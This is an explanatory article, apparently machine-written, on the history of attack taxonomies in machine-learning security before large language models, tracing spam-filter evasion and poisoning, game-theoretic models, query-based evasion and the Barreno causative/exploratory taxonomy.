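# How attacks on machine learning were classified before large language models

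## Learning systems, their attackers and what a taxonomy sorts

In machine-learning security, an attack taxonomy sorts attacks on learning systems by properties such as when the attack happens, what the attacker wants to achieve or what the attacker knows. Researchers developed the early taxonomies in the 2000s, mostly for spam filters and network intrusion detectors, and by 2020 had extended them to malware detectors, deep neural networks and whole commercial products. Large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, came into wide use only after that. Much of the vocabulary for describing attacks on them was therefore developed for earlier systems, and a spam filter is the easiest example to learn it from.

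### How a spam filter reaches a decision

A classifier is a program that puts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter has two, spam and legitimate. A learning algorithm derives the filter's rules from training data, in this case old emails that people have labelled, so nobody writes the rules by hand. Developers then check the filter on test data, which are labelled emails held back from training. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues trained a filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 that had arrived later.

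The algorithm works on features, which are numbers that a program extracts from each email. Sahami and colleagues began with one feature per word, equal to 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not. They then added stock phrases and facts about the message, such as the sender's type of domain and the time of arrival (most junk came at night). With words alone, 97.1% of the messages that the filter classed as junk really were junk. With the additions, the figure was 100%, though on a small test set. The sender controls many of these features, which did not affect the experiment but is important to what follows.

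Their filter was a naive Bayes classifier. Training amounts to counting how often each word occurs in spam and how often in legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write the resulting score as a sum:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each other term is the log-odds of one word, positive if the word is more frequent in spam and negative if it is more frequent in legitimate mail. The filter blocks the email if the total exceeds a threshold. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent within each class. This isn't true of real language, but it reduces the arithmetic to addition.

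University of Washington teaching notes give figures for a training set of 2,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate emails, in which the word "viagra" has a probability of about 11% in spam and 0.43% in legitimate mail. The ratio of these probabilities is about 25, and its natural logarithm is 3.22. Adding the first term, log(2,000/3,000) or −0.41, gives an email with no other informative word a score of 2.81, which corresponds to a 94% probability of spam.

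Whether 94% is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A false positive is a legitimate email that the filter blocks; a false negative is a spam email that it lets through. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues explained that if a false positive is λ times as bad as a false negative, the filter should block an email only when the odds of spam exceed λ, that is, when the score exceeds log λ. For λ = 9, the threshold is 2.20 and the filter blocks the example. For λ = 999, the value implied by the 99.9% certainty that Sahami and colleagues required, the threshold is 6.91 and the email gets through. At that setting, Androutsopoulos and colleagues found that the filter was better than no filter in only one narrow configuration, because a single blocked legitimate message could outweigh all the spam the filter caught. They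 judged it unsafe for any system that deletes blocked mail.

The decision boundary is the set of points at which the score equals the threshold. An attacker can move an email across it by adding words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "meeting" occurs in 10% of legitimate mail and 1% of spam, which gives it log-odds of −2.30. Adding the word to the example email lowers its score to 0.51, well below the threshold of 2.20, without changing the advertisement for pills.

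### Why an adversary differs from drift

A filter's test results predict its future performance only if future emails resemble the training set. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) calls this assumption stationarity. Ordinary changes weaken it, such as new products coming on sale or people changing how they write. Sahami and colleagues had already noted that junk mail changed over time, and they saw this as a reason to use learning, since a filter can retrain, whereas a person has to fix a hand-written rule. Such change is usually called concept drift.

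Spammers change their messages in response to the classifier. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which modelled spam filtering as a game between classifier and adversary, used this to distinguish the problem from concept drift. Learners built for concept drift allow the data to change over time, but not as a function of the classifier itself. Under drift, a better filter stays better until the data happen to change, whereas a spammer responds to the improvement by exploiting the filter's weakest points.

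*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of the field, traces one such exchange. Spammers misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of legitimate email. In 2005 they began putting the whole message inside an attached image, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that reads text in images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, much like the distortion that websites use to keep out bots.

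Testing a spam filter on mail sent later than its training mail can show how well it handles drift, but cannot show how spammers will respond to it, because the people who wrote the test messages had never faced that filter. Sahami and colleagues tested this way, as did Lowd and Meek, whose test messages came from the first week of May 2004 and whose training messages all came from before it. Lowd and Meek concluded that nobody can know a filter's true effectiveness before deployment, and that the next best thing is to build attacks and run them, as analysts do with cryptographic methods.

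### Words for attacks and attackers

An evasion attack changes an input after training so that the model misclassifies it; the added "meeting" is an example. A poisoning attack changes the training data or the training process so that the model learns something wrong. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) tried poisoning a filter that retrained on every message it had just classified. He fed it spam whose body was a single random eight-letter string. The filter recorded each string as a new spam word, which lowered the spam probability of all the others. The attack worked, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get only 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered.

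A system's security can only be judged against a particular attacker. A threat model is a description of what that attacker wants, knows and can do. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Dalvi and colleagues gave their adversary full knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about the classifier to attack it. Black-box is a relative term because, as Biggio and Roli point out, anyone who attacks a classifier knows what task it performs, and so has a fair idea of the data used to train it.

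The taxonomies took their categories of attackers' goals from general computer security, which sorts harms under confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with data or decisions) and availability (legitimate users can use the system). For a spam filter, an integrity violation lets spam through, and an availability violation causes so many mistakes that the owner switches the filter off. A confidentiality violation, which the machine-learning literature mostly calls a privacy violation, lets somebody work out from the filter's behaviour what was in the private mail it trained on. This classification is independent of the distinction between evasion and poisoning. Graham-Cumming poisoned a filter to get spam delivered, but an attacker could also poison one to make it useless.

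### A limit from learning theory

Learning theorists had studied attackers who poison training data well before anyone attacked a spam filter. In their framework, an algorithm must, with high probability, output a rule whose error rate is below a chosen value e. Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, gave algorithms that still succeed when some fraction of the examples is wrong. Kearns and Li (1988), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors (Extended Abstract)*, considered an adversary who picks the wrong examples. The full version, *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proves that the adversary's share of the training data must stay below e/(1+e). For e = 0.1, this limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%, which allows at most 909 such emails in a training set of 10,000.

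The proof constructs two cases that produce the same training data. Take four kinds of email, u, v, w and x, where v is always spam and x is always legitimate. Under rule A, u is spam and w is legitimate, and under rule B these labels are swapped. The disputed kind makes up a tenth of each class, so under rule A spam is 90% v and 10% u, and legitimate mail is 90% x and 10% w. Now let the attacker supply one training example in eleven. Among the examples labelled spam, the attacker plants w if rule A is true and u if rule B is true. Either way, those examples are nine parts v, one part u and one part w. The attacker does the same to the legitimate examples, planting u under rule A and w under rule B. No algorithm can then tell which rule is true, and choosing the wrong one misclassifies a tenth of each class. In general, the attack works once the planted share b equals the genuine share of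 the disputed kind, (1−b)e, where e is that kind's share of the class before the attack. Solving b = (1−b)e gives the bound, b = e/(1+e).

More computing power or data does not help, since the bound holds for every algorithm and sample size. However, it is a worst-case result, in which the algorithm must succeed on any distribution of inputs, against an adversary who knows the true rule and the algorithm's internal state. A particular filter with 10% tainted data may still do well on ordinary mail. A tainted share under 9.1% is not automatically safe either. Kearns and Li show that a rule which nearly minimises disagreements with a large enough sample will meet the target if the tainted share is below e/4, here 2.5%, though finding such a rule may take impractically long.

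Learners can tolerate random errors far better than malicious ones. Angluin and Laird studied labels that flip by chance, independently of one another, and showed that for some classes of rule a learner can cope with any flip rate below one half. Malicious errors are so much harder to handle because the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt, and how. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still cites Kearns and Li for the general lesson that the adversary's share of the data limits how low the error can go. Kearns and Li's theorem covers only poisoning. It doesn't apply to an attacker who leaves the training data untouched and edits an email afterwards, as in most of the early attacks on spam filters.

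### What a taxonomy is for, and how it fails

By 2006, people who sold or wrote spam filters disagreed about whether "Bayesian poisoning" worked. Graham-Cumming noticed that firms with other kinds of filter said it did, while makers of Bayesian filters said it did not. They disagreed partly because the term was used for two different attacks. The chief scientist of one firm, Cloudmark, described innocent words that get a spam email past a trained filter, which is evasion. Another firm, Postini, made the same claim and added that when users report such an email, the filter learns to distrust the innocent words, which is poisoning. An experiment on one attack does not settle a claim about the other. A taxonomy is useful first of all because it gives such people a shared vocabulary.

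A taxonomy can also reveal attacks that nobody has tried. Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks by their influence on training, their specificity and the kind of violation. Combining influence on training with loss of availability, for example, describes an attacker who mistrains an intrusion detector until it rejects so many legitimate connections that the administrator disables it. A defender can test for that attack before anyone tries it. Researchers can also use the taxonomy to compare defences class by class. Barreno and colleagues warned against measuring a defence on a single attack, since adversaries would then move to classes that the evaluation had left out.

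One way a taxonomy can fail is by grouping attacks that need nearly opposite remedies, which makes it a poor guide to defence. Graham-Cumming's early taxonomy has this problem. He divided attacks by result into type I, which get spam delivered, and type II, which make the filter block good mail. His definition of type I includes both word-stuffing and his own dilution attack. But he says that frequent retraining defends against word-stuffing, while the dilution attack depends on a filter that retrains on everything.

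Barreno and colleagues gave their grid columns for integrity and availability but none for privacy, although they observed in the same paper that knowledge of the decision boundary might reveal confidential facts about the training set. Classes can also overlap. A spammer who sends test messages to discover a filter's "good" words, then uses them, has extracted information and evaded detection in one campaign. Researchers also define the same term differently. Biggio and Roli call an attack targeted if it aims at particular inputs or users, and note that other researchers had used the word for attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer. An attack that tries to get one chosen photograph misclassified, with any wrong label, is targeted only by the first definition.

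### A short chronology

Many papers on deep learning treat 2014 as the start of this research, because work by Szegedy and colleagues on image-recognition networks drew wide attention that year. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception and date the field to the spam papers of 2004 and 2005, with work on fake fingerprints earlier still.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | Biometrics researchers mark the points of attack on a diagram of a fingerprint-recognition system; others fool fingerprint readers with moulded fakes |
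| 2004 | Dalvi and colleagues treat spam filtering as a game against an adversary |
| 2005 | Lowd and Meek study attackers who must learn about the classifier before they can evade it |
| 2006 | Barreno and colleagues publish a general taxonomy of attacks on learning systems |
| 2007 | The NIPS machine-learning conference hosts a workshop on adversarial environments |
| 2013–2014 | Szegedy and colleagues fool deep networks with imperceptible changes to images |
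| 2014–2017 | Several groups reconstruct private attributes from models, copy models through queries and detect whether a given record was in the training data; in 2017 others plant hidden triggers in neural networks |
| 2018–2020 | Companies and public bodies turn the academic categories into frameworks for practitioners, among them a matrix of attack techniques from Microsoft and the US non-profit MITRE in 2020 |

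## Evasion as a formal problem, 2004–2012

Spammers were adding innocent words to their messages before anyone had worked out which words they needed, or how many. Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian filtering, argued in 2002 that spammers could not find out, because the words that count as innocent are the names of a person's friends and the terms used in their work, which differ for every recipient. Graham-Cumming, who wrote the POPFile spam filter, tried to find these words for one recipient, himself, and described the results at the MIT Spam Conference in 2004.

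### Two demonstrations on real filters

Graham-Cumming began with what he called a passive attack, in which the spammer gets no feedback. He added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. In his active attack, each copy contained a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when somebody opens the message. According to a BBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each with a fixed number of random words. Whenever a copy got through, he trained a second, "evil" filter on its words. This gave him a small set of words that would get the spam past his own filter.

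The words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". A contributor to an online discussion, *spam classification breaker*, guessed that he had once stayed at a Marriott for a conference in Berkshire. Graham was therefore right that the useful words are personal, but wrong that a spammer has no way of learning them. However, the method took 10,000 messages for one inbox, and anyone who turns off remote images defeats it. The same contributor described an easier trick, sending the spam as a reply to something the victim had posted on a public mailing list, with the victim's text quoted in full.

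Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) examined how well a spammer without feedback could evade filters by choosing words better. It sorted spammers' tricks into four groups. Tokenization attacks split up words that indicate spam, and obfuscation attacks hide them with encodings or substituted letters. Weak statistical attacks add random material, while strong ones add material that the spammer has reason to think innocent. For their test, Wittel and Wu made 1,000 variants of one very short spam message at each of several lengths, using either random dictionary words or common English words.

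One of the two filters tested, CRM114, let nothing through. The other, SpamBayes, classed as legitimate 943 of the 1,000 variants with 100 common words added, and none of those with 100 dictionary words added. With 50 common words, it put 984 in its middle category, "unsure". Graham-Cumming later wrote that 50 words were enough to get past SpamBayes, which is true only if "unsure" counts as getting past.

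These figures depended heavily on the set-up. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a post to the SpamBayes developers' list, Meyer (2004) reported a rerun in which 319 variants passed as legitimate with 50 common words added and 781 with 100. But the unaltered message scored only 0.93 for spam in his rerun, compared with 1.0 in the original test. Graham-Cumming noted another criticism, that the test messages had almost no headers, which most filters rely on. Nobody could yet identify the best possible attack on a given filter, so there was no fixed standard for comparing such results.

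### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues defined one that year. Their model has two players, Classifier and Adversary. Adversary can alter malicious inputs only, turning an input x into A(x), and pays a cost W that is the sum of the costs of the individual feature changes. Classifier may have to pay V_i to measure feature i. Each player also has a utility, U_A or U_C, that depends on the class C assigns to the input and on its true class y. The two players maximise:

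Adversary: Σ P(x, y) × [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

Classifier: Σ P(x, y) × [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − Σ V_i]

The outer sums run over all inputs and their true classes. The spam experiments omitted measurement costs because reading the words of an email takes almost no resources. These costs would matter in a field such as counter-terrorism, where collecting one more fact about a person may take staff and equipment.

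Against a naive Bayes filter, Adversary's best move is what Dalvi and colleagues called the minimum cost camouflage. Let the gap be the amount by which a spam message's score exceeds the filter's threshold, and let g_i be the amount by which adding word i lowers the score. Adversary then has to solve an integer program:

minimise Σ W_i δ_i, subject to Σ g_i δ_i ≥ gap, with each δ_i equal to 0 or 1

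Here δ_i is 1 if Adversary adds word i. Suppose that the gap is 3.5, that each added letter costs 0.1, and that Adversary has four words to choose from (the numbers are invented):

| Word | Cost | Gain | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 0.7 | 2.3 | 3.29 |
| agenda | 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.17 |
| draft | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.00 |
| memo | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.75 |

Choosing the words that lower the score most per unit of cost gives "meeting" and "agenda", which lower it by 4.2 at a cost of 1.3. "Meeting" and "draft" lower it by 3.8, which is still enough, at a cost of 1.2. No other combination that lowers the score enough has as low a cost. "Meeting" and "memo", for example, lower it by 3.4, which is slightly too little. Adversary makes the change only if getting the spam delivered is worth more than 1.2.

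When there are many words, finding the combination that takes the least effort to add is as hard as the knapsack problem, which has no known method that is fast in every case. To make this faster, Dalvi and colleagues rounded the log-odds to whole steps, so that a program can solve for small gaps first and use those answers to solve larger ones. If every word takes the same effort to add, the problem is easy, because Adversary can add words in order of gain, largest first.

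Classifier responds by working backwards from the email it receives. The adversary-aware filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that an optimal Adversary would have turned into that email, including the email's own probability as spam if Adversary would have left it alone. An advertisement for pills that contains "meeting" and "draft" and scores just under the threshold now looks suspicious, because the same advertisement without those words is likely spam.

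### What the adversary-aware filter achieved

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Adversary earned 20 for each spam message delivered. It could therefore afford 20 added words at a cost of 1 each, 200 added characters at 0.1 each, or 20 replacements of words by synonyms. These are the results when blocking a legitimate message was ten times as bad as missing a spam message:

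| Adversary's options | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Spam missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not applicable |
| Add words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| Substitute synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam message past naive Bayes, but the adversary-aware filter undid all of the damage. When the adversary added words, the aware filter also blocked no legitimate mail, while naive Bayes blocked two legitimate messages. An optimal adversary seldom sends spam unaltered, so an email that looks like unaltered spam is more likely to be legitimate than it would be without an adversary.

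Dalvi and colleagues' result depends on strong assumptions. Both players know each other's costs and utilities, and Adversary knows the filter's probabilities. Adversary also believes that it faces ordinary naive Bayes, while Classifier assumes that Adversary plays optimally against that filter and has not tampered with the training data. Dalvi and colleagues accepted that full information was unlikely in practice, but thought each side could make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek objected that this attacker, though well informed, knew nothing of the defence.

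That last assumption matters a great deal, as the four-word example shows. If the spammer adds all four words, the score drops by 6.8, to 3.3 below the threshold, and removing any one of the words would still leave it below. A minimum cost camouflage never contains an unnecessary word, so this email can't be the minimum cost camouflage of any spam message. The aware filter therefore makes no correction and lets the email through, as naive Bayes does. The spammer needs only ten extra letters to evade the defence. The figure of 93 missed messages is therefore for an attacker who behaves exactly as the defender expects.

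Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for several rounds, with each side learning from the other's last move, and it never settled. In the word-adding version, Adversary added the words that the filter most strongly associated with legitimate email. The next filter, trained on that spam, no longer treated those words as signs of legitimate email. Adversary then switched to other words, so the old ones disappeared from spam and became signs of legitimate email again. Classifier's utility alternated between two values.

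### Evasion by asking the filter

Lowd and Meek removed the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, then learns more about the filter through membership queries, submitting inputs and seeing how the filter classifies them. A spammer could do this by opening an account behind the filter and sending that account test messages.

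The attacker has an ideal message, the one that would sell best, and every change from it adds to a message's cost. If a_i is the cost of changing feature i by one unit, the cost of a message x is the sum of a_i × |x_i − ideal_i|. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter accepts. Lowd and Meek counted a type of filter as vulnerable if an attacker can always find an accepted message whose cost is within a fixed factor of that minimum, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

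"Adversarial Learning" (Lowd and Meek, 2005) proves that if features can take any value, an attacker can evade a linear classifier at a cost within a factor of 1+ε of the minimum, for any ε above zero. A linear classifier, such as naive Bayes, adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Both the score and the attacker's cost are sums, so changing a given feature lowers the score by a fixed amount per unit of cost. If one feature lowers the score by 2 per unit of cost and another by 1.25, closing a gap of 10 costs 5 with the first and 8 with the second. Any mix of the two costs more than 5, so the attacker needs to change only the feature with the best rate.

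To find a point close to the boundary, the attacker changes the blocked message one feature at a time towards the accepted one until the filter's decision changes. From there the attacker varies each feature in turn until the decision changes again, and the distance gives that feature's relative weight. Each query of a binary search halves the remaining uncertainty, so the attacker can make ε as small as desired.

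Most spam filters of the time used Boolean features, because a word is either in an email or not. The attacker therefore cannot keep increasing the best feature and has to combine several. Even learning whether a feature ever matters can be intractable. Suppose a filter has four features with weights 3, 5, 9 and 0.5, and blocks any email whose total is above a threshold. If the threshold is 12, the fourth feature can change the outcome, because 3 + 9 is exactly 12 and adding 0.5 puts the total above the threshold. If the threshold is 11, the fourth feature never matters, because no combination of the other weights adds up to exactly 11. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a feature matters is NP-complete, using the classic hard problem of deciding whether some subset of a list of numbers adds up to a given total.

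The attacker can still find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided that all changes count equally. Lowd and Meek's procedure starts from a message the filter accepts and treats each difference from the ideal spam as a change. It undoes any unnecessary change, then replaces two changes with one wherever the filter still accepts the result. It stops when neither step works. If some acceptable message needed fewer than half as many changes, at least one of them would lower the spam score more than the two weakest changes in the current message combined, and the procedure would have found that swap.

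The attack was tested on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, which sets all its weights jointly to predict the labels. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median attack on naive Bayes changed 23 words and took 261,000 queries. With only the 1,000 most common words, it changed 34 words but took 25,000 queries. For every filter and word list, at least half the disguised messages needed no more than 17% more word changes than the minimum, and none needed more than 50% more, while the theorem allows up to 100% more. These figures exclude the runs that never found a starting point near the boundary, which were 16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy.

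### Good words and what they cost

Hundreds of thousands of queries is a lot for one message. In their separate study of good-word attacks, Lowd and Meek looked for word lists that a spammer could reuse across many messages. The table shows how many words it took to get half of all blocked spam through, with the number of queries in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
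| Best list found without feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by querying | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found by querying | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The lists in the top row contain words that are common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam because so much spam already contained them. Whether the queries are worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek judged that 100,000 queries would be reasonable to get 10 million messages past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

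The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same rate of false positives, so ordinary accuracy tests would have favoured it. But it was much easier to evade by querying, because its weights were more extreme. The feature most indicative of legitimate mail could supply 63% of the change in score needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

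The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. Under the strongest attack, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. After retraining on spam that contained the good words, both filters blocked about as much as they had originally. However, the test spam used words from the same lists, so the experiment did not measure what happens when spammers query the retrained filter and find new words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

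### Looking for an equilibrium

This exchange is in equilibrium when neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists if every alteration either costs one unit or is impossible, but they considered the general problem intractable. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, made it more manageable by fixing the order of play. They used a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The adversary leads by choosing how to transform its messages, anticipating the classifier's reply. The classifier then observes the result and picks the best rule in response.

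Kantarcioglu and colleagues ran simulations with six made-up attributes and equal penalties for both kinds of error. An adversary earned 0.19 per message by changing nothing and 0.50 when changes were free. When changes reduced the profit from each message, the best strategy found earned only 0.20, even at the lower of the two rates tested. They concluded that defenders should choose features that are expensive to alter, such as the sender's network address, over the words of the message. The simulations used bell-shaped distributions and a limited set of transformations, so the figures are weak evidence about real spam.

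Brückner and Scheffer continued this line of work from 2009 under the name "prediction games". They studied games in which the learner and attacker choose simultaneously, and later a Stackelberg version in which the learner moves first and the attacker responds to the finished model. The Stackelberg version better matches a deployed filter, which spammers can probe for as long as they like.

### Evasion without reconstructing the filter

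Lowd and Meek's attack on continuous features estimates all the weights of a linear classifier, which in effect reconstructs the filter. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that an attacker can evade a much wider family of classifiers without reconstructing them. This family consists of all classifiers for which either the blocked inputs or the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Examples are linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that accept whatever lies inside a sphere around normal behaviour.

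Suppose the blocked set is convex and cost is again a weighted sum of changes. The inputs that cost at most C then form a diamond around the attacker's ideal input. With D features, the diamond has 2D corners, each of which changes a single feature. The attacker queries the corners. If the filter blocks them all, it also blocks everything inside the diamond, by convexity, so evasion must cost more than C. If it accepts one, the attacker has an evading input of cost C. The attacker then tries a larger diamond in the first case or a smaller one in the second, each time halving the uncertainty about the minimum cost on a logarithmic scale.

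If the highest and lowest possible costs differ by a factor of 1,024 and the attacker wants to come within 10% of the minimum, seven rounds of queries are enough. With 1,000 features, that is at most 14,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also gave a variant that needs fewer, and proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than there are features. An attacker who wants one good evading input does not have to map the filter's whole boundary, which for a general convex set can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features.

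If the accepted set is the convex one, the evading input that requires the least change need not lie at a corner. For this case, Nelson and colleagues used a randomised search in which the number of queries per round grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features. This is polynomial but impractical for a spam filter with thousands of features. The difficulty of evasion also depends on how change is measured. The longer version of the work, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), showed that if the blocked set is convex and change is measured by straight-line distance, near-optimal evasion can require exponentially many queries.

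### Cost, knowledge and queries as measures

Later taxonomies could describe an evasion attack by how much the attacker changes, what the attacker knows beforehand and how many queries the attack takes. In such a taxonomy, white-box and black-box attacks are two ends of a scale of attacker knowledge. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) still gives query strategies for evasion and adversarial classification separate headings. Attackers later also used queries to copy whole models, while those with full knowledge of a model could use its gradients to find the most effective changes.

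The usefulness of all three measures depends on how accurately they model the attacker. A count of changed words gives removing the product's name the same weight as removing "the", unless someone sets the weights by hand, as Lowd and Meek's cost function allows. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker can query any point in feature space, but acknowledged that a real attacker has to send an email, and that finding one that produces a chosen set of feature values is generally difficult.

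## The three-axis taxonomy of influence, violation and specificity, 2006–2011

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a single scheme that covered both attackers who alter only the training data, like Kearns and Li's adversary, and attackers who never alter it, like Lowd and Meek's spammer. Their running example was a network intrusion detector, a program that learns to label network events as normal or as intrusions. They used "attack" only for actions against the learner, and "intrusion" for the break-ins the detector is supposed to catch.

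### The three axes

The first axis, influence, is whether an attack affects training. Causative attacks alter the training process through control over some of the training data, while exploratory attacks leave training unchanged. The 2006 definition added that exploratory attackers use other techniques, such as probing the learner, to discover information about it. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), which presented a fuller version of the scheme, instead defined exploratory attacks as those that exploit misclassifications without affecting training.

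The second axis is the security violation, which the 2006 taxonomy divided into integrity (harmful inputs get through) and availability (the system becomes unusable). The third axis, specificity, runs from targeted attacks, which concern one input or a few, to indiscriminate attacks, which concern any input in a broad class.

In *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) considered causative attacks the more fundamental attacks on learning. Many kinds of system handle cleverly altered inputs badly, but an attacker can teach a wrong rule only to a system that learns from data. He still thought exploratory attacks were worth studying, because learned rules have regularities that an attacker may be able to exploit.

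### Eight classes of attack

Two options on each axis give eight classes. The examples below come from Barreno's thesis and the 2010 paper.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Send harmless traffic resembling one particular virus, so that the detector learns to let that virus in | Train a spam filter to block a competitor's bid for a contract |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Do the same for any of several exploits that could deliver the same payload | Send spam containing a whole dictionary, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |
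| Exploratory, targeted | Reword one chosen spam message until the filter accepts it | Send intrusions that seem to come from one innocent machine, so that the detector blocks it |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Alter many different exploits and use any that the detector misses | Do the same with the addresses of many machines |

Causative integrity attacks are perhaps the least intuitive, since the attacker begins by sending something harmless. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages contain the same nine words, so they look identical to a filter that only records which words occur. If the filter retrains on the harmless version as legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to accept the advertisement. The spammer has to wait for the retraining,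 and the trick works less well for words that the filter already associates strongly with spam, such as "Viagra".

### The taxonomy as a game

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, described an attack as a game with four steps:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, H.
2. The attacker, who may know H, chooses two procedures. A(train) tampers with the training data, and A(eval) tampers with the data that the finished classifier will have to judge.
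3. The defender collects training data, including any that A(train) has contaminated, and H produces a classifier f from them.
4. The classifier judges new data, including any that A(eval) has contaminated. Comparing each prediction f(x) with the true label y shows how well it did.

The influence axis determines which moves the attacker can make. An exploratory attacker has no procedure A(train) for influencing the training data and can affect only step 4. A causative attacker can also affect the learned classifier f, and can coordinate the training and evaluation procedures, for example by poisoning a spam filter and then writing spam that the poisoned filter will miss.

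The violation and the specificity determine which errors the attacker wants in step 4. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues expressed this as a cost function C, with a total over the evaluation data of:

Σ C(x, f(x), y)

The taxonomy assumes for simplicity that any loss to the defender is a similar gain for the attacker. Suppose a filter delivers two spam messages, one advertising pills and one advertising watches, and blocks one legitimate invoice. If each error the attacker wants counts as 1, an attacker who wants any spam delivered scores 2, and one who wants only the watch advertisement delivered scores 1. An attacker who wants legitimate mail blocked in general also scores 1, but one who wants to block a particular bid scores 0.

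The attacker commits to procedures in step 2, before the classifier exists, but does not have to commit to particular messages. In the 2010 version, the procedure A(eval) can use the trained classifier, so a spammer can commit in advance to querying the filter until it accepts some version of a message. Barreno and colleagues pointed out that the adversary in Dalvi and colleagues' game cannot respond to the finished classifier in this way.

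### Changes to availability, and the addition of privacy

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues defined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes effectively unusable. By that definition, an attacker who gets a filter to deliver nearly all spam violates availability as well as integrity. The 2010 paper defined availability attacks as those that cause denial of service, usually through false positives, which would make the same attack mainly a violation of integrity. Huang and colleagues mentioned both kinds of error in their list of definitions, but only false positives in their explanation of it.

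Even with the narrower definition, the violation axis describes the immediate harm, not the attacker's final aim. A spammer might cause false positives to get a filter switched off, so that all the spam gets through. Barreno and colleagues classed this as an availability attack, although the spammer wants the same result as in an integrity attack.

In 2006 the group had remarked that a decision boundary might reveal training data. Their taxonomy still had no class for such leaks in 2010, but they proposed the subject as a direction for future research. They noted that the way a spam filter treats certain keywords could leak the contents or senders of a user's typical mail. They suggested measuring such leaks in bits, but saw that this would not measure the harm. A nine-digit social security number and a nine-digit postal code are equally long, but exposing the social security number does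 far more damage.

Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third kind of violation, in which the adversary obtains information from the learner that compromises the secrecy or privacy of the system's users. This increased the number of classes in the taxonomy from eight to twelve. They discussed privacy separately because they considered it qualitatively different from the other violations.

"Adversarial Machine Learning" (2011) described a brute-force exploratory attack on privacy. The attacker knows every record in a database except the last, and can query a system that releases statistics or a trained model based on the full database. For each possible value of the missing record, the attacker simulates how the system would respond. The attacker then queries the real system and picks the value whose simulated responses best match the real ones. In the causative version, the attacker also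 chooses what the other records contain.

The defence they favoured was differential privacy, a guarantee that Cynthia Dwork had introduced in 2006. A randomised system M satisfies it if, for any two databases D1 and D2 that differ in one record, and for any response t:

log [P(M(D1) = t) / P(M(D2) = t)] ≤ ε

If ε is 0.1, each response is at most about 10.5% more likely with one database than with the other. The candidates for the missing record then produce nearly the same responses, so an attacker with a limited number of queries cannot reliably tell them apart. However, the randomness needed for this guarantee makes the released statistics or model less accurate.

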